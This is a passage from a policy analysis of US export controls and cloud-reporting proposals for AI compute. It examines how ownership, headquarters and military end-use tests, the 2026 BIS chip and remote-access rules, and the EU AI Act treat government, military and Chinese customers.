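A listed organisation can also use a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" that extended listings to unlisted foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, cloud hosting might then need authorisation if a listed party had such a stake in the customer's corporate group. BIS suspended the rule that November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, and China suspended its new export controls on rare earths in return (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

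This shows the risk of basing a shared rule on a definition that one government can suspend in a trade negotiation. A 50% ownership test also works better for companies than for public bodies, because a Chinese research institute usually belongs to a ministry, an academy or a university by administrative order and has no shareholders.

### What the customer does

The US export rules on military end users apply whether or not a user is named on a list. They define a military end user as a country's armed services, national guard or national police, most government intelligence bodies, or anyone whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. A military end use means putting an item into a weapon or other controlled military product, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain one.

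This definition covers the police as well as the PLA itself, whatever the PLA plans to use the compute for. If China copied the definition and applied it evenly, the FBI would arguably count as a military user, so a shared rule meant to cover only armed forces would need a narrower definition.

Contractors are harder to classify because the provider would have to know what their contracts are for. The definition sets no minimum share of military work, so one missile-guidance contract might be enough to make a research institute a military end user, even if its other 39 contracts are for hospitals and railways. A company that writes payroll software for a naval base could argue much more convincingly that it does not support weapons.

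BIS publishes a list of some military end users to help exporters, but it is not exhaustive, so a customer's absence from it does not show that the customer is civilian. Exporters cannot protect themselves by declining to ask, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. This standard helps against providers that ignore evidence of a military customer, such as a uniformed officer on the account, but much less when a customer lies convincingly.

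Stricter rules apply to military-intelligence end users, which are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces. American citizens and companies need a licence even for services that support these bodies in China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points data-centre operators to a BIS policy statement of May 2025 on chips used to train AI models. In it, BIS warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train models for Chinese parties, where the models are meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

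These tests measure the right thing, but they will miss a contractor that does not disclose its military work. They can also classify a whole institute as military because of one department's project. They do not count a developer as military merely because a PLA unit downloads its published weights.

### Where the customer or its owner has its headquarters

A provider that cannot tell what a customer does can still try to find out who owns it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a headquarters test for advanced chips. From 17 November of that year, exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to an organisation if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule applied wherever the organisation itself was located, so a Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery at a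 subsidiary in Singapore.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then moved the headquarters test to a different part of the regulations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it did, and that the licence requirement applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

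The law-firm commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to make "rigorous" checks, including of who ultimately owns the buyer. A certificate of incorporation is not enough, because a company may be headquartered elsewhere. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou.

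A company can also move its headquarters, as the AI-agent developer Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025. A provider applying the test before and after such a move could reach opposite answers about much the same people and software. Foreign-owned businesses in China raise the reverse problem. A European carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary has a European ultimate parent, but one could argue that the subsidiary itself is headquartered in China.

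Even when a provider correctly identifies where a customer is headquartered, the location does not show whether the use is military. A PLA signals unit and a Hangzhou clothing retailer are both headquartered in China. BIS has still made the headquarters test the centre of its newest controls, probably because it is the only test a provider can apply without knowing what happens inside the customer's account.

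### The January 2026 chip-licensing rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) mostly bases the decision on use instead. Before January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, provided the chips are shipped directly from the United States to a user in China or Macau and the applicant makes several certifications about the users.

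The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, and that no such user, nor anyone on the Entity List, will get remote access to them. The data centre receiving the chips must describe how it screens its customers, and the applicant passes this description to BIS along with a list of remote users from China, Russia and the other named places. For a data centre in China, that list could include nearly every customer. There is no minimum rental size, so even a student renting one chip for an afternoon would belong on it.

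The conditions also cover models trained on the chips. If the recipient rents out its computing, the applicant must verify that the recipient and its cloud customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. They must also not give military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a Chinese laboratory that rents H200s under such a licence from publishing the resulting weights, because publication transfers them to everyone.

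Much of this depends on statements that pass from the cloud customer to the data centre, then to the exporter and then to BIS. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 extra applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include screening a large data centre's customers. The rule lets BIS check certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before they are exported, but it does not require an independent check of the users.

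Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a heated debate over whether these controls are too weak or so strong that they make sales practically impossible. Both complaints can be right, since a dishonest data centre operator can leave a name off the list even if honest operators find the list and the limits on weights unworkable.

The rule also keeps a strict ownership test for Chinese companies abroad. An exporter can ask for case-by-case review if a Hangzhou company wants H200s for its data centre at home, but BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

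### The November 2026 remote-access rule

In November 2026 the United States extended the headquarters test from owning chips to renting them. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the aim was to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence when it knows that the data centre receiving the chips will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to customers from China and the other listed places.

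If a data centre begins to supply that much compute to Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if neither took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that were already supplying that much when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The threshold applies to the computing power at one data centre or across "linked" ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A customer could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, 3,500 chips in total, without any one site exceeding the threshold, although training one model across them would be difficult.

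It is less clear whether a data centre must add up the compute of all its Chinese customers. Suppose ten unrelated companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site. Together they have about 15,800,000 TPP, which is over the threshold, but each has only 1,580,000. BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in some places and for "companies" in others, and the two wordings point towards different totals. Morrison Foerster recommend that the industry address the threshold and the method of aggregation in its comments to BIS.

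The rule makes one exception based on use. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, do not need the licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not believe they pose the same national security threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent a very large number of chips abroad to rank clothes for shoppers. An ownership test alone requires very little information from the customer, but under this exception the provider must also decide whether to believe the customer's stated use, since the same general-purpose chips can also train a language model.

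### Does the rule cover ministries and armed forces?

The wording also raises a question about government customers, because a ministry or an army is not a company in the ordinary sense. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explains the main licence duty, in the new section 744.24(a)(1), it refers to computing power supplied "to or for an entity headquartered in" a listed place. But it uses "companies" in the summary and in the passages on the 90-day deadline and on data centres that start serving Chinese customers later. Lawyers and journalists have repeated both versions. Wiley's alert uses "entity", while Morrison Foerster uses "companies", as does *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

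The main duty is better read as covering ministries and armed forces. The export regulations define a "person" to include governments and their departments, and the Entity List names police bureaus and a PLA university, so "entity" in this area of law normally includes public bodies. This reading also fits the rule's purpose. BIS wants to prevent the use of American chips for weapons development and cyber-espionage, so it would make little sense to require a licence for a civilian manufacturer but not for the PLA.

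The scope of the two other provisions is less certain. An agency's explanation helps to interpret a rule but does not replace the binding text. Morrison Foerster describes the 90-day provision, section 744.24(b)(3), as applying to data centres that serve "companies". A Malaysian data centre that was already renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese ministry could argue that the deadline does not apply to it, because a ministry is not a company. BIS would probably answer that the provisions belong together and should have the same scope, but the literal wording would support the data centre.

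The phrase "ultimate parent company" leaves a further gap because, read literally, it excludes a parent that is a ministry. Suppose a Chinese ministry sets up a non-profit research institute in Singapore with its own director, premises and head office. The institute would have neither a Chinese headquarters nor a Chinese parent company, so the test would not cover it. The test would cover the same institute if a Chinese state-owned company had set it up.

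Some of the unevenness may come from how the government produced the rule. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's outlet that, in the fellow's experience, this had never happened before with a BIS rule. The fix is simple in any case, since a shared rule could refer to "any organisation, including a government body or armed force" and to "the organisation that ultimately controls it".

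### How much training the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Because TPP already combines speed with bit length, the total speed can also be worked out without choosing a chip. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold gives a peak of:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} \times 10^{12} = 7.5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

At 40% of peak, that is $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 386 days, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP ten times as long.

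The result depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because each 8-bit operation counts for half as much. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same 40% could finish the $10^{25}$ run in a little over six months. A reporting rule based on operations and an export rule based on TPP can therefore diverge as training methods change.

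A customer just below the limit can still train a large AI model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with similar arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. At that rate, 760 chips could do the same training in about five months. Most known military purchases are far smaller. For example, the 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 are about 2% of the threshold.

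The threshold makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a leading model at a single foreign data centre without a licence, but it does not prevent smaller military work, such as adapting an existing model for the PLA on a few dozen rented chips.

### Four users under the tests

Four example customers make the differences easier to see. The first is an invented private AI laboratory in Hangzhou that has no military contracts and publishes its model weights. The second is a large cloud firm resembling Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list, denies military ties, and is assumed not to be on the Entity List. The third is an invented state research institute that is on neither list but has forty contracts, one of which is to improve missile guidance for the navy. The fourth is the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is real.

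| Test | Private AI laboratory | Large cloud firm | State research institute | Jinan centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | No match | No match | No match | Match since 2021 |
| Section 1260H | Not listed, but could fit the definition through its location or partnerships | Listed | Fits only if it does commercial work | Fits only if its computing services count as commercial |
| Military end user | No | Depends on disputed facts | Probably, because of one contract | Probably, given the reasons for its listing |
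| Military-intelligence end user | No | No, though it may serve one | No | No public evidence |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Using H200s in China under the January rule | Possible, but it needs BIS's permission to publish weights | Possible, if it screens and names its users | Ruled out if it is a military end user | Ruled out |
| Renting over 12,000,000 TPP abroad under the November rule | Licence needed | Licence needed, except for recommender systems | Licence needed if the rule covers every "entity" | Licence needed if the rule covers every "entity" |

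The private laboratory fails only the headquarters test, but that test affects it more than it affects the other customers, because laboratories that train large models are the most likely to need more than 760 chips. The laboratory's row does not change if a PLA contractor later downloads its model. But it could immediately become a military end user if it signs a contract to adapt the model for a weapon, and a provider might have no way to find out.

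Large cloud firms are hard to classify because they are both customers and providers. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba warned the November rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. When such a firm rents chips in Malaysia and sells the capacity to a European bank, it is still headquartered in China, but there may be no Chinese military user in the chain.

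The state research institute is the hardest of the four to write a rule for, because the missile contract might use 2% of its computing or 80%. Testing each project would work better than labeling the whole institute, but the provider would have to rely on the institute to say which computing jobs belong to which contract.

BIS listed the supercomputing centre at Jinan in April 2021 along with six other Chinese supercomputing organisations, which it linked to supercomputers for military users and weapons programmes. The centre is also known as the Shandong Computing Center and is affiliated with Qilu University of Technology, so a provider would need to recognise more than one name.

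The centre still sought Nvidia products after it was listed. Lu and Lee reported in Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) that an official procurement site had announced the result of one of the centre's tenders on 17 June 2026. The winning bidder, a company in Tianjin, offered RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers for 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. The standard RTX 5090 needs an American licence for sale to China, but Nvidia makes special versions for the Chinese market, and the notice did not make clear which version the centre was buying. Shops in China can sell the DGX Spark to ordinary customers, but that does not make it lawful to supply one to a listed organisation without a licence.

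The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch", but the price shows that the batch was small. At the American list price of about $2,000 each, the whole sum would buy eleven RTX 5090s with a combined TPP of roughly 74,000, or 0.6% of the November threshold. The buyer was the centre's "Edge Intelligent Computing Team", and the notice contains no evidence of military use. It shows that a listed centre could buy openly under its own name through a Chinese seller, which is a failure of enforcement more than of identification.

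The November rule narrows BIS's earlier view that remote access is not an export, but on its face does not abolish it. If the Jinan centre rented 500 H100s in a foreign data centre, the total would be about 7,900,000 TPP, too little to trigger the new licence duty, although the provider would still have to rule out military intelligence and the other prohibited uses. The Jinan centre cannot lawfully receive one American graphics card without a licence, but it might be able to rent several hundred much more powerful chips.

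### Choosing between ownership and use

An ownership test relies on facts that seldom change and that a provider can often find in company records. Two providers assessing the same customer will usually reach the same answer, and the customer gains little by misrepresenting its work. But the test treats every Chinese organisation alike, although only a tiny share of them are known to have won PLA contracts.

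The headquarters test works even less well for finding military users inside China. Nearly all customers of a data centre in Guizhou have their headquarters in China, just as most customers of a data centre in Virginia are American. The test can identify foreign customers, which is what export officials need, but it would put almost everyone at each site in the same group. If a shared reporting rule exempted military users or treated them differently, each country would need another way to separate its army from its universities and shops.

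A use test makes that separation, and it is fairer to the private laboratory and to the institute's railway engineers. But it depends on what customers disclose. The recommender exception and the January certifications both rely on customers to describe their own work. A military exemption from reporting would also reverse the usual incentive to appear civilian.

A drafter can reduce the problem by asking separately whether the customer is part of the armed forces and whether a particular job is for them, two questions that American rules often combine. Official records or a ministry's confirmation can often answer the first. For the second, a provider could require the customer to name the organisation that ordered or paid for each large training run, which is more specific than a general statement of purpose and easier to disprove later. Someone would still have to compare the answer with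 the contract. American officials cannot do this in China on their own authority, because they need the cooperation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce even to visit a buyer and check where its chips have gone.

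## How US cloud and reporting proposals treat government and defence customers

American export rules sort Chinese users by who owns them or what they do. The Commerce Department's two 2024 reporting proposals divide customers only into American and foreign. Neither has a clause about ministries or armed forces, so how they treat a state customer depends on general words such as "entity" and "person".

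### Who counts as a foreign customer

Trump (2021), in *Executive Order 13984*, told the department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers and set out the main definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried them into its cloud proposal of January 2024 almost word for word:

- a person is "an individual or entity"
- an entity is "a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization"
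- a US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, an "entity organized under the laws of the United States" or of any jurisdiction within it, or "any person located in the United States"
- a foreign person is "a person that is not a United States person".

The list of entities does not mention governments, but a ministry is an organisation in the ordinary sense, and American practice supports treating it as an entity. *Executive Order 13694*, which declared the underlying cyber emergency in 2015, uses the same definition. When President Obama amended that order in December 2016, the sanctioned "entities" in its annex included Russia's military intelligence directorate and its Federal Security Service.

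It is harder to tell whether the proposals cover US government agencies. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the United States unless the context indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not use a patent-review procedure open to any "person". The court has been more willing to treat foreign governments as persons. In 1978 it held that India could sue for triple damages as a "person" under antitrust law, although it had held in 1941 that the United States could not do so.

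The identity check does not depend on whether a Pentagon agency counts as a person. The agency would be either a US person or not a person at all, so it could not be a foreign person.

### What providers would collect and report

Each American provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would record the customer's name, address, payment method, email and telephone details, and the location from which it will use the service. The provider would also log the IP addresses the customer connects from. An organisation would also have to name its beneficial owners and the country under whose laws it is organised. Providers would keep these records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

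The address rule allows for customers that are not companies, since a body that "is not a business" may give its address for inquiries instead of a principal place of business. The ownership rule is hard to apply to such bodies. A beneficial owner must be an individual who owns at least a quarter of the customer or has "substantial control" of it, and no individual owns a share of a ministry. A provider would therefore have to decide whether the minister, the head of government or a party secretary has "substantial control", a phrase the bureau asked commenters to help define.

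Providers would not have to ask what the compute is for or whether the customer is part of an armed force. The bureau estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify a customer, verify the details and record them. An employee could check a registration document in that time, but could not discover that a research institute has a missile contract.

Most of the information would also stay with the provider. Every year, the provider would certify its programme to the Commerce Department and send figures such as its total number of customers and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, but not the customer list. Officials would learn a particular customer's name from a training report or by requesting the records during an investigation.

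A training report would be due within 15 days of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could lead to training a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's measures for protecting the weights, and any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years.

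The proposal gives no threshold in operations. The bureau planned to set one in later interpretive rules, and until then the threshold was $10^{26}$ operations, from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A report was due because of what the model might be able to do, even if the customer had no hostile intentions. The examples of malicious uses include "target selection and prioritization", which an army might want for lawful purposes.

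The words "for, or on behalf of" extend the duty to training done for customers who do not rent chips themselves. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company on hardware that it keeps in somebody else's building, and must report the run. An American contractor hired by a foreign defence ministry to train a model in the same way would also have to report it, even though the ministry never opened a cloud account.

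### An American defence agency

A US defence agency that rents from a US provider falls outside the proposal because it is American, as any other American customer would. Once the provider has established that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the rules, including the duty to report training, do not apply to the account. The provider must still use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be American, so an account opened by someone abroad would not be exempt just because it was in the agency's name.

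The nationality test can also make American military work reportable. Suppose the Pentagon hires a British company to train a very large model, and the company rents chips from an American cloud provider. The provider must report the training run because the company is a foreign person. The report will name the company, but none of the required details would show that the Pentagon ordered the run.

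Executive Order 13984 has a security clause, section 7(d), under which nothing in the order restricts "authorized intelligence, military, law enforcement, or other activities in furtherance of national security". This protects the agencies' own operations but does not clearly excuse a provider from checking a customer. If an American intelligence agency used a shell company in Cyprus to rent servers, the provider would see a foreign company and have to record its details. The proposed regulations do not repeat the clause.

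A foreign army would have little success relying on section 7(d). The order does not specify who must authorise the activity, but elsewhere it excludes from "malicious" cyber activity only what is "authorized by or in accordance with United States law". The natural reading is that section 7(d) also requires American authority.

### A foreign ministry

The proposal covers a foreign government ministry that rents from an American cloud provider, because the ministry is a non-American organisation and no clause exempts foreign governments. It makes no distinction between allies and rivals. If Britain's Ministry of Defence trained a sufficiently large model on an American cloud, the provider would have to tell the Commerce Department how big the run was, when it would finish and how the ministry protected the weights. The United States did not offer similar reporting in return.

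Because the definition of a US person includes "any person located in the United States", an embassy in Washington or a foreign army's purchasing office in Virginia could argue that it qualifies. The argument would fail if a minister in its home country exercised substantial control over the account, since every beneficial owner must also be a US person. A provider would still have to work this out for itself. A shared rule could avoid the problem by classifying a public body by the government it belongs to.

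Putting the duty on the provider solves one problem with state customers, the difficulty of punishing a foreign ministry. The proposed civil penalty is up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Someone who breaks the rules wilfully could face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A provider that failed to report a ministry's $139 million training run could therefore face a civil penalty of up to $278 million, whatever the ministry preferred.

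### A PLA-linked firm that uses a reseller

Suppose a software company in Chengdu with a PLA contract rents American cloud capacity from a reseller in Singapore. The American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that have their own identification programmes, so the reseller would have to collect and verify the same details from its customer. If officials asked for the reseller's written programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. The provider would also have to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had failed to fix serious shortcomings.

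The check would show that the customer was a Chinese company and who its main owners were, but not that it had a PLA contract, because nobody has to ask about contracts. If the company then trained a model above the threshold, the reseller would have 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider would have to forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. For smaller work, which includes nearly everything in the public PLA notices, the company's name would stay in Singapore unless an investigator asked for it.

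The proposal is less clear about longer chains of resellers. The bureau's explanation describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, which would exclude a Malaysian company that buys from the Singaporean one. But the proposed definition does not specify which provider the reseller must have an account with, so it could cover the Malaysian company.

The company in Chengdu could avoid the proposal by renting from a Malaysian firm that owns its own data centre. The proposal covers only computing services owned by a US person or operated on American territory, and it does not count a provider's foreign subsidiary as an American provider. It would not apply even if the company used American chips there, although since November 2026 the remote-access rule has required a licence for large amounts of such use.

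### A Chinese state laboratory with its own machines

The proposal regulates only sales of computing time, so it would not cover a state laboratory in Shenzhen that trains on its own chips, even if the laboratory's model were ten times the size of any that a foreign customer had trained on an American cloud.

### Who could receive an exemption

The cloud proposal's exemptions are mainly for providers that deter abuse, though Section 7.306 would let the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider, a foreign reseller, or "any specific type of Account or lessee". The detailed procedure deals with providers and resellers. An applicant needs a programme, approved by its board or senior management, for detecting and responding to signs of malicious activity. It can improve its chances by cooperating with law enforcement and joining an industry group that shares threat data. The secretary would have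 to consult the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the heads of homeland security and national intelligence before deciding.

The words "type of ... lessee" could allow an exemption based on the kind of customer. Under the executive order, the Commerce Department could probably have exempted the defence ministries of NATO members as a class, because the order makes a finding about security practices optional. The bureau's text makes that finding compulsory, so officials could not exempt the ministries just because they belong to allies. They would first have to conclude that the ministries follow good practice in preventing abuse of cloud services.

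Neither type of exemption could cover training reports. Section 7.306 leaves the training-report duty and the penalties in force for everyone, so an exempt provider could skip the identity checks for an allied ministry but would still have to report the ministry's large training run. A military customer would ask for the opposite, since it may object strongly to disclosing what it trains but seldom to disclosing that it rents computers.

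### How the bank rule differs

American banks must also have customer identification programmes, but their rule excludes government agencies from the term "customer". The definition, in FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*, does this by referring to a list of groups exempt from the rules on reporting large cash transactions. The list covers federal, state and local agencies, bodies that exercise governmental authority on their behalf, and companies whose shares trade on the main American stock exchanges.

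The exclusion covers only American government bodies, so a New York bank would have to verify the identity of a Chinese ministry that opened an account there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not copy the bank rule's exclusion for government agencies. Its proposal defines a customer as "any individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" for an account, and lists no exceptions. It did take from banking the programme's name, the requirement that a provider form a "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity, and the 25% ownership test. Both rules leave out American agencies and cover foreign ministries, but the bank rule leaves the agencies out because they are government bodies, while the cloud proposal does so because they are American.

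Governments drafting a shared rule would have to choose between these approaches, because they could not exempt every domestic customer and still learn about large domestic training runs. If China and the United States both adopted the bank rule's approach, each would exempt its own agencies. The category of bodies that exercise governmental authority would then be hard to apply in China, where a city government may own a computing centre through an investment company and also use it to deliver public services. The centre's managers could argue that it was a public authority when a regulator asked for reports and a business when they applied for foreign chips.

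### What commenters argued about

Before drafting the cloud proposal, the Commerce Department asked for comments in a September 2021 notice and received 21. Its summary of them does not mention government customers. The comments on definitions were about whether to include the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, which commenters opposed, and whether to cover companies that sell finished software instead of raw computing.

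Commenters disagreed more about exemptions. Many wanted providers that followed a set of good practices to be spared the cost of identity checks. Others thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose. Some doubted that the checks would work at all, because skilled attackers know how to get past them. This objection is weaker for a ministry that rents computing power openly than for a hacker with a stolen card, but it applies fully to a military unit that uses a front company.

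The January 2024 proposal then met strong opposition from industry. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the rule had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm companies, users who value their privacy and ultimately national security. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the September proposal's use of computing thresholds. These objections concern cost, privacy and whether compute is a good measure of danger, so a negotiator will not find an American position on reporting by armed forces in them.

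### The September 2024 proposal

The September proposal would require anyone who trains a model or acquires a cluster above its thresholds to report it. Under the Federal Register notice, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a developer that counted it as one would report half the correct total. After its first report, an organisation would have to report every quarter, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new, until it had confirmed this seven times in a row.

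The bureau wanted the information to benefit the armed forces. It based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to survey American industry's ability to support national defence. It said officials needed to know whether advanced models would be available, reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use. The bureau did not discuss whether defence agencies, the intended users of the reports, would also have had to file them.

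The reporting duty fell on a "covered U.S. person", which the bureau defined much like a US person in the January proposal. A federal agency that trained its own model would probably not have had to report. Courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government, and the Defense Production Act's own definition of the word names state and local governments but not federal ones. The bureau also expected no more than 15 organisations to exceed the thresholds and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". The opposing argument is that the bureau's definition covers entities organised under American law, which could include the Department of Defense because Congress created it by statute.

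Most federal laboratories would have had to report under the proposed rule because contractors run them. This is true of all but one of the 17 national laboratories that the Energy Department owns. Lawrence Livermore in California, which helps design nuclear weapons, is run by a limited liability company, which is an entity organised under American law. The Naval Research Laboratory is part of the navy. If both laboratories had trained the same model on the same number of chips, Livermore's operator would have had to report it and the navy probably would not.

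Livermore's largest computer also shows how the two thresholds work for a state laboratory. El Capitan has about 44,500 chips, each with a peak of roughly $0.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second for 16-bit numbers:

$$44{,}500 \times 0.98 \times 10^{15} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

This is less than half the $10^{20}$ at which an owner would have to declare a cluster. But running at 40% of its peak, the machine could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about 66 days, and the operator would have to report that run. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced a larger machine for Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its peak would be at least twice the cluster threshold.

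Like Livermore's operator, a private contractor that trained a model for the Pentagon would have been a covered US person. The proposal has no exception for military or classified work and no secure channel for reporting it, since companies were to send their notices by email. One law might have required a contractor to report a secret training run that another law forbade it to disclose. The reports would at least have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

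The two proposals would have covered different users:

| Who trains the model | Identity check under the January proposal | Training report under the January proposal | Report under the September proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence agency on a US cloud | No, once the provider knows it is American | No | Probably not |
| Contractor-run US national laboratory on its own machine | No | No | Yes, by the contractor |
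| US company working for the Pentagon | No | No | Yes, by the company |
| Foreign ministry on a US cloud | Yes | Yes, by the provider | No |
| PLA-linked firm using a foreign reseller of a US cloud | Yes, by the reseller | Yes, through the reseller and the provider | No |
| Chinese state laboratory on its own machine | No | No | No |

China could adopt both proposals with "Chinese" in place of "American". Each government would then receive reports about its own companies and about foreigners who rent computing power from them. The Pentagon and the PLA could both train models on their own hardware, and neither government would receive reports about the other military's models, so the rules would be reciprocal but give a negotiator very little.

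### Where the proposals stand now

Neither proposal has taken effect. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database of technology regulation, lists no action on the cloud proposal after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review all government actions taken under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new AI policy. Executive Order 13984, which he had signed at the end of his first term, remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice of 24 March, extends the cyber emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026. It lists both orders among the steps taken under the emergency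 and marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

The cloud proposal rested on both orders, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. The instruction to check foreign customers' identities still stands, and the department could complete that part of the rule at any time. The instructions to report large training runs and to make providers police their foreign resellers are gone. Officials might try to rebuild the reseller checks from the older order, which mentions a "sub-lessee" of cloud services, but that order does not mention AI training. The renewal in March preserved the legal basis for further action but did not turn the proposal into a rule.

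The order that required the September proposal is no longer in force. The Defense Production Act could still be used for a new survey of AI developers, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The bureau used those powers to send companies a compulsory questionnaire in January 2024, before it proposed regular reports. A future administration could do the same without a new statute, but it would have more difficulty using the act to survey the Pentagon.

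### Bills before Congress

Legislation could cover the government's own training more securely, but only if the text includes it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is one of the frontier AI bills before the Congress that ends in January 2027. It would require developers of systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

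The bill defines a developer as a "person" who builds or owns such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that trained a model and sold it to the air force would meet this definition. The air force probably would not, because "person" is presumed to exclude federal agencies and a model it trained for its own pilots would not be for use in commerce. The bill would therefore cover most models that companies train for the government, but few if any that agencies train themselves. Any other bill that places duties on a "person" or a "company" without mentioning federal agencies is likely to have the same gap.

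Congress has closed such gaps before. The Clean Air Act's definition of a person includes "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States", so a naval shipyard has to follow the pollution rules that apply to a private one. The president may exempt a government facility when the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and every January the president must report the exemptions and the reasons for them to Congress.

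## How European and Chinese rules exempt defence and security users

The definitions in the American proposals would have excluded most of the government's own training of military AI models. European lawmakers stated the exemption explicitly, and Chinese lawmakers gave the Central Military Commission authority over military data and networks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 already requires developers that offer a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU to notify the European Commission if training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under Article 52, they must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the threshold after about 14 days.

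Under Article 51, a model of this size is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also document the compute and time used in training, and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' training, and the developer's notice covers the model, not its buyers.

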